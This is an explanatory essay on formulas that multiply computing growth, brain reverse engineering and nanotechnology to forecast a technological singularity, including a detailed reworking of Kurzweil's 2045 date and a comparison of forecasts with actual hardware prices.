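# Singularity formulas that multiply computing power, brain reverse engineering and nanotechnology

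## What a singularity formula is and what it multiplies

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress becomes too fast or too strange for people living today to follow or predict, usually because an intelligence greater than ours is driving it. Some arguments for expecting one are little more than multiplication. They start from several decades of growth in computing power, bring in what scientists would learn by working out how the brain does its job, bring in the gains that engineers hope to get from building things atom by atom, and let these compound. Written out, the argument looks like this:

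G = H × S × N

G is the total gain over a stated number of years. H, the computing factor, is how many times more computation people have at the end of the period than at the start. S, the software factor, is the gain from knowing how to use that computation. N, the nanotechnology factor, is the gain from making computers, instruments or goods with atomic precision.

If computing power doubles every two years for forty years, it doubles twenty times, so H is 2²⁰, or about a million. If brain research also makes software 100 times more effective and nanotechnology contributes another factor of 1,000, then G is about 1,000,000 × 100 × 1,000, or a hundred billion. The factor of a million resembles a measured trend, but the 100 and the 1,000 are invented for this example, and together they make G 100,000 times larger.

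The three-factor formula is a reconstruction that condenses arguments several writers made between the 1980s and 2005. No published text appears to state it outright. The closest is a short article by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), in which he estimated the brain's raw power at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. He expected a desktop computer built with mature nanotechnology to deliver 10²⁵ gate operations per second, a gate being the smallest logical switch in a computer. Given software that could exploit this power, he wrote, one such machine would have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people, figures that come from dividing 10²⁵ by 10¹⁶ and by 10¹³.

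Merkle's passage includes all three ingredients but does not treat them as separate multipliers. Nanotechnology provides the computing power, so H and N are one number. That number matters only if someone develops the software, and Merkle's only support for assuming this will happen is his confidence that programmers will eventually succeed.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil treats the ingredients more separately. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he describes separate mathematical models for computers, the reverse engineering of the brain and miniaturization. The table of contents of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) shows a similar division, with one chapter on the capacity of computers and brains and the next on achieving "the software of human intelligence" by reverse engineering. *The Singularity Is Far*, a sceptical review by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, summarizes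 the book as claiming that advances in AI, neuroscience, nanotechnology and other fields will let people transcend biology by about 2045. *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, a critique from biomedical engineering by Loeb (2015), reduces the idea to exponential growth in electronics and brain science, leaving out nanotechnology. The schematic product is therefore a fair summary of a family of arguments, but it should not be attributed in full to any one of them.

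### The terms inside the factors

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* describes a quantity as growing exponentially when it multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time, instead of increasing by a constant amount. The pace is usually stated as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every d years grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T years. Kurzweil also claims to find "double" exponential growth in the record, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. This growth is faster still, but the quantity remains finite at every date.

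Factors this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. Multiplying factors means adding their orders of magnitude, so the example above comes to 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 orders of magnitude.

Most versions of H rely on Moore's law, a name used for at least two different claims. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling roughly every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. Futurists have widened the claim to computing speed, or to price-performance, meaning the speed that a fixed sum such as $1,000 will buy. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one instance of a trend that he sees across technologies from electronics to biology, and his tables measure calculations per second, or cps. Widening the claim is legitimate, but evidence for the narrow claim does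 not automatically support the wide one. The choice of doubling time also matters, since forty years of growth gives a factor of about a trillion at Moore's original pace and about a million at his revised one.

The software factor, S, in the older formulas comes from reverse engineering the brain, which means measuring and modelling it to find out how it works, then reproducing its functions in software. Whole brain emulation instead runs a detailed computer model of one particular brain, copied from a scan, and the people running it need not understand how the brain works. Somebody who understands what a piece of brain tissue computes may find a way to compute it with less computing power, and that reduction belongs in S as a multiplier. An emulation that copies every detail brings no such reduction, at least at first. It may lead to a working mind, but only by using a great deal of H.

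More recent forecasters often put algorithmic efficiency in the same place in the formula, meaning how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

Molecular nanotechnology, the source of N, is a proposed method of making machines and materials by using programmed control to position atoms or molecules. The everyday term "nanotechnology" is broader and also covers fine powders, coatings and ordinary chip-making.

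### Where the parts came from

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam gave no quantity or date. He also did not say which of them chose the word, though later writers generally credit von Neumann.

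Seven years later the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. A machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines, which could in turn design still better ones. Good called this an intelligence explosion. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), already includes two of the three factors, computing power and an understanding of the brain. In a passage quoted on the website organism.earth, he expected computers to reach a pulse speed perhaps a million times that of the brain, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be massively parallel as well. He also wrote in the paper that designing one would require a better understanding of the brain, or of thought, or of both. He thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built before the year 2000.

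Eric Drexler added the remaining factor, nanotechnology, in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, which popularized the idea of molecular machines that could build almost anything, including faster computers.

The dates came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, whose *Technological Singularity* (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become intelligent, networks that become intelligent, close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human mind. Three of the four depend on better hardware. Because hardware had improved steadily for decades, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In this argument, software delays progress rather than multiplying it. Vinge thought writing it would probably involve many false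 starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain.

Later work was more numerical. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated the brain's processing power and how long computers would take to match it, considered possible ways of creating the software, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have brain-equivalent hardware in the 2020s. He also argued that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as researchers' access to faster computers, which comes close to saying that S grows with H.

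That was once a minority position. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1970s his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, humorously put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". They disagreed about which factor was scarce, and data on hardware growth could not have settled the disagreement. Kurzweil's position is somewhere between theirs. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he expects machine hardware to overtake human brains in the 2020s, concedes that software doubles much more slowly, and looks to reverse engineering of the brain to close the gap.

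### Which singularity the product is about

By the time Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the subject, the word had collected nine meanings. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists them:

- accelerating change
- self-improving technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation
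- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes
- an inflexion point, where growth along an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and starts to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people if any find plausible

He sorts the main uses of "singularity" into accelerating change, the intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, and the prediction horizon. A large G has different implications for each.

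Accelerating change is exponential or faster growth in technology, together with the economic and social change that accompanies it. The product fits this meaning best, since G is an amount of growth. However, a steady exponential grows by the same percentage in every period, so it has no special year. Anyone who wants a "point" has to choose it by a separate criterion, usually a level that the curve will cross.

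An intelligence explosion, in Good's sense, requires output that feeds back into the process that produced it. H × S × N includes no such feedback. A large product could show at most that the machines needed to start an explosion might exist by a certain date.

The prediction horizon is the point after which people with present-day minds can no longer tell what will happen. This meaning is the furthest from the arithmetic, because a quantity of computation does not by itself make the future unpredictable. Vinge, who made the idea well known, based it on the arrival of minds greater than ours. Without them, he thought, a surge of technology would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In his usage, G could be a hundred billion and there might still have been no singularity.

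In the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that computation, memory and intelligence will reach vast levels without becoming infinite, so he is not using "singularity" in its mathematical sense.

### Products, dates and feedback

The formula as written is a static product that compares two moments and gives a ratio. It doesn't give a date, though people often read one into it. Estimating a date requires extending a trend until it reaches a chosen level. If that level is R times today's and the doubling time is d years, the wait is d × log₂R years.

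In August 1992, Vinge reports, the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, and the participants disagreed about the power of the brain. One minority put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, in which case the shortfall might be as much as ten orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude is about ten doublings, and ten is about thirty-three. With an assumed doubling time of two years, computers would match the brain by about 2012 on the first estimate and about 2058 on the second. The two groups' dates would differ by some 46 years even if they agreed on every fact about computers.

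An extrapolation of this sort does not require acceleration. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start, eventually passing the human level and continuing to rise. The crossing would still look sudden to people who barely notice differences among systems far less intelligent than they are.

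A feedback model is an equation in which the rate of growth depends on the level already reached, so that better technology speeds up further improvements. Some of these equations have a finite-time singularity, meaning that the solution becomes infinite at a specific date. A static product cannot do this, however large its factors. Sandberg advises treating the infinity as a sign that the equation will stop applying before that date, but not as a reason to discard the model, since it may describe growth well until it breaks down.

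### What to ask of any such formula

The units need checking first, because a ratio doesn't show them. Merkle got his figure of a trillion people by dividing gate operations by brain operations, but the low end of his range for the brain rests on estimates that count additions. A digital computer needs dozens of gate operations to add two numbers, so the trillion ought to shrink by at least a factor of ten. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, instead rates a brain by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour, in millions of instructions per second. A factor from one of these schemes has to be converted before it can be used in another.

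A formula must also specify whose computer H describes, because computing power can grow at different rates for the typical machine and the largest one. In a published exchange between Moravec and Hanson (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress depends on the median researcher's machine or on the largest machine any researcher can use. If it depends on the median, he pointed out, giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest could greatly speed up the field.

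Every factor measures a gain since a base year, which must be the same for all of them. If H is measured from 1990 and S from 2020, their product does not describe the gain over any actual period. Merkle's figure has no base year because he measures his machine against a brain. His result is a multiple of human ability, so it cannot be compared with a G that measures growth since a given date.

The threshold is the level at which the author thinks something happens, and most authors base it on the brain. Loeb's main objection is that the threshold keeps rising. He compares AI to space travel, where rockets improved quickly but astronomers enlarged the known universe even faster. In the same way, he argues, engineers can now put about as many transistors on a chip as there are neurons in a brain, but neuroscientists have found that a single neuron handles information in a vastly more complex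 way than a transistor. This is a strong objection to equating transistors with neurons, but a weaker one to someone who only wants a machine to do what people can do, since such a machine need not copy the neuron's complexity if a simpler method works. Loeb himself accepts that dense networks of crude artificial neurons could make whole professions obsolete.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail unnoticed. If the gain in N consists of faster computers, and H already extends the growth of computing to the same date, multiplying them counts the same machines twice. A failure in software could also lower H. Vinge thought that if the brain turned out to be ten orders of magnitude ahead, hardware improvement would level off early in the new century, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work it required.

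This formula has no term for factors such as money, energy, experiments that can't be sped up, or the chance that one of the technologies never arrives. Sandberg argues that using simple models makes people show their assumptions, and that seeing how the answer changes with an assumption may be more useful than the answer itself. In the opening example, removing the gain from brain research reduces the result from a hundred billion to a billion. Removing the gain from nanotechnology as well leaves a million, which comes from the forty years of doubling alone.

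## A complete example: how Kurzweil reached 2045

The year 2045 is probably the best-known date that arguments of this kind have produced, and anyone can reproduce it with pencil and paper. Kurzweil (2005) gives the argument in a few paragraphs of *The Singularity Is Near*, under the heading "Setting a Date for the Singularity", in his chapter on matching the brain's computing capacity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, breaks the argument into eight steps in its commentary *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. It cites pages 113 to 120, but the relevant section of the Viking hardcover starts on page 127, and the "1940s" in AI Impacts' last step is a slip for the 2040s.

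### The calculation

Kurzweil rates one human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), which he rounds up from estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. He allows for ten billion people, or 10¹⁰, so all human brains together come to 10²⁶ cps.

In 2005 the world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computation, and Kurzweil expected this to reach $1 trillion by 2030. He estimated that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, the equivalent of ten brains. A trillion dollars is 10⁹ times as much, so a year's spending would add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps, as much computing capacity as all human brains combined.

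Kurzweil does not call this the singularity, because he thinks it falls short of a profound expansion of human intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps. The same trillion dollars would then buy 10³⁵ cps a year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he sets the date at 2045.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
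| Yearly spending on computation | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New capacity per year | 10²⁶ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| New capacity ÷ all human brains | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

Kurzweil gives a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ cps for the computing capacity added each year in the early 2030s. For the upper figure, he assumes that specialised chips and idle computers borrowed over the internet together raise what $1,000 buys from 10¹⁷ to about 10²⁰ cps.

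The whole calculation fits in one line:

R = (M ÷ 1,000) × P ÷ 10²⁶

R is the ratio of a year's new computing capacity to the capacity of all human brains, M is the year's spending in dollars, and P is the computing speed that $1,000 buys. Because M is the same in both columns, the rise in R from one to a billion comes entirely from P. The growth in spending before 2030 contributes only a factor of ten, or a little over three doublings. So the 2045 date depends almost entirely on how fast computers get cheaper.

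### Thirty doublings in thirteen years

"Early 2030s" and "mid-2040s" are loose terms, but 2032 and 2045 are reasonable readings of them. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps in those thirteen years is a billionfold increase. That takes about thirty doublings, or one roughly every five months.

Kurzweil gives no doubling time in this passage, and the ones he gives or implies elsewhere are all longer. In *So what is the singularity?*, a set of questions and answers from the same year as the book, Kurzweil (2005) says that information technologies double in power about once a year, which makes them a billion times more powerful in thirty years. In the same chapter as the 2045 calculation, he estimates that if he had underestimated the brain's requirements by a factor of a billion, the singularity would come about twenty-one years later.

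In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil compares a mobile phone with the computer he shared as a student at MIT. The phone is a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain per dollar. He expects another billionfold gain in the next twenty-five years. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives a doubling time of about sixteen months.

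Each of these rates gives a different date when applied to the same starting point of 10¹⁷ cps for $1,000 in 2032. Only the first date in the table is Kurzweil's own, and the others are calculated from the rates.

| Rate of improvement | Years for a billionfold gain | $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps in |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the 2045 calculation | 13 | 2045 |
| Implied by his estimate of the delay | 21 | 2053 |
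| Interview of 2009 | 25 | 2057 |
| Doubling every year | 30 | 2062 |
| Doubling every sixteen months | 40 | 2072 |
| Doubling every two years | 60 | 2092 |

The most likely explanation for the five-month doubling time is that the two ends of the calculation come from different curves. Kurzweil credits a 2005 personal computer with a little over 10⁹ cps. If that figure doubles every year for twenty-seven years, it reaches about 10¹⁷ in 2032, which is what he needs for the early 2030s. His figure for the mid-2040s is far above what annual doubling would give and much closer to the accelerating curve in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005).

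In the appendix Kurzweil argues that the doubling time itself has been shrinking, from three years early in the twentieth century to two years in the middle of it and one year by 2005. He fits the historical data with a double exponential:

P = 10ᴱ, where E = 6 × 3.4ᵗ − 11

Here t is the number of centuries since 1900, and E is an exponent of ten. In 1900, E is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or a little more than a day. By 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. Kurzweil concludes from the curve that $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computation in about 2023, one cent buys the same amount in about 2037, and $1,000 buys the equivalent of the whole human race in about 2049.

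The appendix therefore puts the decisive milestone about four years later than the chapter does. For the starting point, 2032, its formula gives about 10¹⁹ cps, more than a hundred times the chapter's figure. For 2045 it gives about 10²⁴·⁴ cps, about one-fortieth of the chapter's 10²⁶. With a trillion dollars of spending, new capacity in 2045 would be about 25 million times that of all human brains, and it would not reach a billion times until 2049.

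The higher starting point also agrees better with what Kurzweil wrote elsewhere in 2005, that by 2030 a thousand dollars of computation would be about a thousand times more powerful than a human brain, or 10¹⁹ cps. So the 10¹⁷ in the dating passage is the figure that doesn't fit. A defender of the passage could start from its upper estimate of 10²⁰ instead, which leaves only twenty doublings before 2045, at about eight months each. But then the yearly output of the early 2030s would already equal a thousand human races, and Kurzweil would have to explain why that wasn't enough for the Singularity.

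The version of the argument in the appendix is better because a single stated curve connects all its dates, but it still requires a lot of acceleration. The doubling time falls from about fourteen months in 2005 to ten in 2032 and eight in 2045, and it doesn't reach five months until the 2080s. If the acceleration stopped in 2032 and the computing power that $1,000 buys then doubled every year, it would reach 10²⁶ cps in about 2055, or in about 2077 if it doubled every two years.

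### How much the threshold matters

Kurzweil has a good answer to people who distrust his estimate of how much computation the brain needs. Because computing power grows exponentially, even a very large error in the estimate delays the singularity by relatively few years. He writes that if the brain needs a thousand times more computation than he thinks, the singularity comes about eight years later, and if it needs a million times more, about fifteen years later.

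A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so Kurzweil's eight-year delay implies a doubling roughly every ten months. With a doubling every year the delay is ten years, and with a doubling every two years it is twenty. The defence holds as long as computing keeps improving quickly, but the original date depends on the same condition, so a slowdown would weaken both.

His appendix contains an example. The 10¹⁶ figure is for reproducing what each region of the brain does. Simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ cps, a thousand times as much. If we use this higher figure, assume that computing power doubles every two years from 2032, and keep everything else in the chapter, the date moves from 2045 to about 2112.

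Lower thresholds change the predicted date just as easily. With annual doubling from 2032, yearly production reaches a thousand times the capacity of all human brains in about 2042 and a million times in about 2052. These would all be exponential forecasts in Kurzweil's style, based on the same data and differing only in the choice of threshold.

### Where the brain and nanotechnology come in

The 2045 calculation has no number for the software factor, S. Kurzweil says that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient", but he treats reverse engineering the brain as a condition that must be met in time. In the question-and-answer piece, he expects effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and both the hardware and the software for human-level intelligence by the end of that decade.

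If the condition is met, he counts every calculation that people buy as though a brain were performing it. If it isn't, the trillion dollars spent in 2045 will buy a great many fast computers that nobody knows how to make intelligent. The date is then the later of two dates, one for hardware and one for software:

singularity date = max(hardware date, software date)

Taken literally, this means the software could arrive in 2045 instead of 2029 without delaying the singularity. Kurzweil would probably reject this reading, because he expects human-level machines to redesign themselves in an ever faster cycle before 2045, and a late start would leave them less time to do it.

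The calculation already includes some of the benefit of understanding the brain, though, because that understanding makes the unit smaller. Kurzweil can use 10¹⁶ cps instead of 10¹⁹ only if researchers learn what each region of the brain does well enough to reproduce it without copying every neuron. Multiplying his ratio of a billion by another thousand for insights from brain science would count that thousandfold reduction twice.

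Nanotechnology is even harder to see, because it is inside P. Kurzweil did not expect ordinary flat chips to carry the trend through to the 2040s. His hardware chapter opens with three-dimensional molecular computing, which he calls the sixth paradigm of computing, and his favourite candidate is circuitry made of carbon nanotubes, cylinders of carbon atoms about a nanometre wide. He estimates that a cubic inch of it would be about a hundred million times more powerful than a human brain, or 10²⁴ cps. To provide 10²⁶ cps, $1,000 would therefore have to buy a hundred cubic inches of this material, about the volume of a large carton of juice, at ten dollars per cubic inch.

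In 2005 researchers had made individual components of such circuits, but nobody was manufacturing whole computers from them. The curve therefore depends on something at least as good as nanotube circuitry arriving on schedule and becoming cheap. Kurzweil also expected nanotechnology to produce table-top factories in the 2020s and blood-cell-sized robots that could scan the brain from inside. The robots might help meet the software condition, but neither they nor the factories add to the 10³⁵ cps.

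In terms of the three-factor formula, Kurzweil's date comes from H alone. H already includes N, and the date holds only if S is ready by then.

### What AI Impacts objects to

AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil wants to know the total stock of machine computation that exists beside human brains, but counts only the flow, the computation people buy in a single year. AI Impacts considers this gap minor, and the arithmetic supports that view. If yearly production doubles every year and no machine ever wears out, the total stock approaches twice the latest year's production, because earlier years add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Counting the stock would then bring the threshold forward by a year at most. If production doubled every two years, the threshold would move forward by about three and a half years.

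AI Impacts also questions the step from equal capacity to greater ability. Kurzweil lists several advantages that machines have over people, such as accurate memory, easy sharing of skills and the ability to run at full power all the time, but having some advantages doesn't make a machine better overall. This is a serious problem for the early 2030s, when his ratio of machine to human capacity is only one and any inefficiency would leave machines behind. It matters much less in 2045, when the ratio is a billion. If machines used their computation a thousand times less effectively than brains do, the effective ratio would still be a million.

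Kurzweil's choice of a billion is harder to defend. AI Impacts accepts that it might work as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened, but sees no reason why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. Kurzweil's best reply would be that he means something more specific than disruption. In the question-and-answer piece, he describes machines that match human intelligence as a precursor, and reserves "singularity" for the time when technical progress is so fast that people without enhanced intelligence cannot follow it. This distinction explains why he would want a later date than 2032.

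It doesn't explain why the later date should be when the ratio reaches a billion. The number seems to come from the units Kurzweil used. His milestone is the year in which $1,000 buys as much computation as the whole human race has, and he expected the world to spend $1 trillion a year, which is a billion times $1,000. If he had expected it to spend $10 trillion, the ratio in the same year would have been ten billion. The calculation doesn't connect either number to how fast technology would advance or to what an unenhanced person could follow. Elsewhere in the same piece, Kurzweil writes of a future civilization with its intelligence multiplied "trillions-fold".

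The strongest objection concerns software. According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil argues that software will develop quickly in some sense but never measures its progress in years or compares it with progress in hardware. This is slightly unfair, since he expects the software to take about a decade longer than $1,000 hardware with the capacity of a brain, which he puts at around 2020. But he has no way of deriving that decade. He reports that the resolution of brain scanning and the databases of brain scans and models both double every year, and that working models follow soon after the data.

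A doubling time gives a date only if the target is known. For hardware, Kurzweil sets a target of 10¹⁶ cps, which critics can dispute. For software, he gives no number of scans or level of resolution at which the brain would count as understood, so we can't tell whether twenty more doublings would be enough. The most carefully quantified part of the argument therefore depends on a condition that he can date only by judgment.

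### The 2024 version

In the sequel, Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by text alone, by 2029, and he still puts the singularity around 2045. He also remarks that other forecasters have moved towards his view. The consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his date of 2029 in May 2022 and later moved to as early as 2026. As evidence of progress, he pointed to working simulations of brain regions in 2005, but in 2024 he relies heavily on large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

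His figures for hardware are less aggressive than before. He writes that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the earlier book came out. That is roughly thirteen and a half doublings in eighteen years, which agrees with his doubling time of sixteen months. Whether or not this matches the curve he drew in 2005, he considers the singularity to be on schedule.

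Kurzweil has also changed the size of the gain he predicts. Instead of machines a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, he now writes that people will "extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045". The old figure compares a year's production of computers with the whole human race, while the new one compares an enhanced mind with its biological part. To compare the two, we can divide the older calculation's 10³⁵ cps among ten billion people, which gives each person the equivalent of a billion brains. On that basis the target has fallen by a factor of perhaps a hundred to a thousand. At sixteen months per doubling, computing power would reach the lower target between nine and thirteen years sooner.

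The newer numbers are also more consistent with each other. Kurzweil expects people to connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. By then, he writes, the nonbiological part of their minds will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. Growing from a thousand times to a million times takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at his stated rate, so a thousandfold gain in about 2032 would become a millionfold gain in 2045. Reaching "many" millions by 2045 would require an earlier start, a larger initial gain or faster doubling, but the doubling time could still be much longer than five months.

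Nanotechnology, however, has to do more than in the older calculation, which needed it only as a source of cheap computing. In 2024 Kurzweil defines the singularity as a merger with AI, in which nanotechnology lets people expand their brains directly with layers of virtual neurons. Under that definition, the singularity would not happen by 2045 unless someone had found a safe way to connect computers to living brains, however cheap the computers and however good the software.

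## The computing factor: decades of growth measured against a brain

Like Kurzweil's date, most dates of this kind depend mainly on how fast computers get cheaper. Computing power is also the only one of the three factors with a long record of measurements behind it. H is 2^(T/d) for T years of growth and a doubling time of d years. Over thirty years, that gives very different results for doubling times that all sound plausible:

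| Doubling time | Doublings in 30 years | H | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 1,000,000,000 | 3.3 |
| 18 months | 20 | 1,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 2 years | 15 | 33,000 | 6.6 |
| 3 years | 10 | 1,000 | 10.0 |

From the same starting point, a forecast that computing power doubles every eighteen months gives a figure 32 times as high after thirty years as a forecast that it doubles every two years.

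### What to count

Besides Moore's count of components per chip, forecasters can use the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, the speed of the largest machine, or the combined speed of all the world's computers. These measures grow at different rates because they depend on different people's decisions. Component counts rise when manufacturers learn to print smaller features. Speed per dollar also depends on how well designers use those components and on what buyers will pay. The largest machine's speed can double in a year without better chips if somebody buys twice as many of them. The world's total grows with everybody's spending on computers.

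Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, written at the Future of Humanity Institute, is a good source for the older rates. They fitted exponential curves to records of computer speeds and prices, and reported how long each quantity takes to grow tenfold. Multiplying that time by 0.3 gives the doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, covers recent rates for AI chips and the computation used to train AI systems.

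| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, at Moore's revised pace | from 1975 | 1.41× | 2.0 |
| Speed of one off-the-shelf computer (Sandberg and Bostrom) | to 2007 | 1.38× | 2.1 |
| Speed per dollar, computers in general (Sandberg and Bostrom) | to 2007 | 1.51× | 1.7 |
| Speed of supercomputers (Sandberg and Bostrom) | to 2008 | 1.8× | 1.2 |
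| Speed per dollar, AI chips (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 |
| Total speed of AI chips sold per quarter (Epoch AI) | since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.75 |
| Computation in the largest training runs (Epoch AI) | since 2020 | 5× | 0.43 |

The two rows for speed per dollar both show growth of about 50% a year after inflation, although one covers decades of ordinary computers and the other covers three years of chips designed for AI. Thirty years at the newer rate gives an H of about 160,000. Thirty years at the rate in the last row would give nearly 10²¹, which is not credible.

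### Better chips, more chips and more money

Training means adjusting an AI system on large amounts of data before anyone uses it. To find out why training runs have grown so quickly, Epoch AI examined 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest when it came out. The speed of each chip rose by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of the run by 1.53. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth are proportional to their logarithms. Faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth, more chips for two-fifths and longer runs for a third.

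Splitting the growth into spending and computing per dollar gives a similar result. Training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year, and each dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before. The product is 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth (range four to six) that Epoch AI measures directly. The periods don't match exactly, but on these figures about three-quarters of the growth comes from spending.

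If computing power per dollar keeps improving at the current rate, a fixed budget will buy about 54 times as much in ten years. Fivefold annual growth would multiply computing power by almost ten million over the same period, so spending would have to rise to make up the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a fourfold increase each year. Five more years at that pace would raise its annual spending from $40 billion to about $41 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

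The length of training runs is also limited, because a developer who trains for several years finishes with a system based on old chips and methods, and a rival who started later can overtake it. Epoch AI expects that if runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute could slow after 2027, unless developers make up for it with even more chips.

### Forecasts against real hardware

In his question-and-answer piece, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by 2020. His curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* reaches that level by about 2023.

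Testing these predictions requires choosing a unit. Computer makers usually quote speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a binary form of scientific notation. Each number may take up 64, 32, 16 or fewer binary digits (bits), and a chip that supports shorter numbers usually runs faster on them. Kurzweil doesn't state the precision of his "calculation", so a generous test uses 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI.

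In 2020 Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip, cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, according to Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). It reaches that speed only in 16-bit arithmetic. At that price, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the earlier prediction.

Graphics cards for video games offer more computing power per dollar. The next table gives the top speeds of three Nvidia cards in 16-bit matrix arithmetic per $1,000, based on their launch prices in September 2020, November 2022 and January 2025. The prices don't include the rest of the computer.

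| Year | Kurzweil's curve | Card and launch price | Speed per $1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | RTX 3080, $699 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 7× |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | RTX 4080, $1,199 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 66× |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | RTX 5080, $999 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 490× |

Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would shrink the gap by less than a factor of two. The newest card is four times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic, and counting that speed would reduce the last shortfall to a factor of about 120. With either adjustment, the forecast would still become less accurate each year, because Kurzweil's curve rises 2.2-fold a year by the mid-2020s, while real prices have improved by about half that factor or less.

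Kurzweil's forecast for the largest machines was much more accurate. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer passed that mark in November 2011, in 64-bit arithmetic. Governments could keep a supercomputer on schedule by paying for more processors, which a buyer limited to $1,000 can't do.

Moravec's forecasts have held up best. In the 1980s he predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030, and the V100 performed ten times as many in 2020. He later estimated the brain at 10¹⁴ operations per second and expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s. Gaming graphics cards have done so, but this count is generous because he was thinking of general-purpose instructions, and a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it performs the same simple arithmetic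 on thousands of numbers at once.

Moravec and Kurzweil made similar assumptions about hardware, but Moravec's target was a hundred times lower and his dates left more room for error. Kurzweil acknowledges that some estimates of the brain's computing power are a hundred times below his own. If he had used one of them, his forecast would also look correct given today's hardware.

### Why smaller transistors stopped making computers faster

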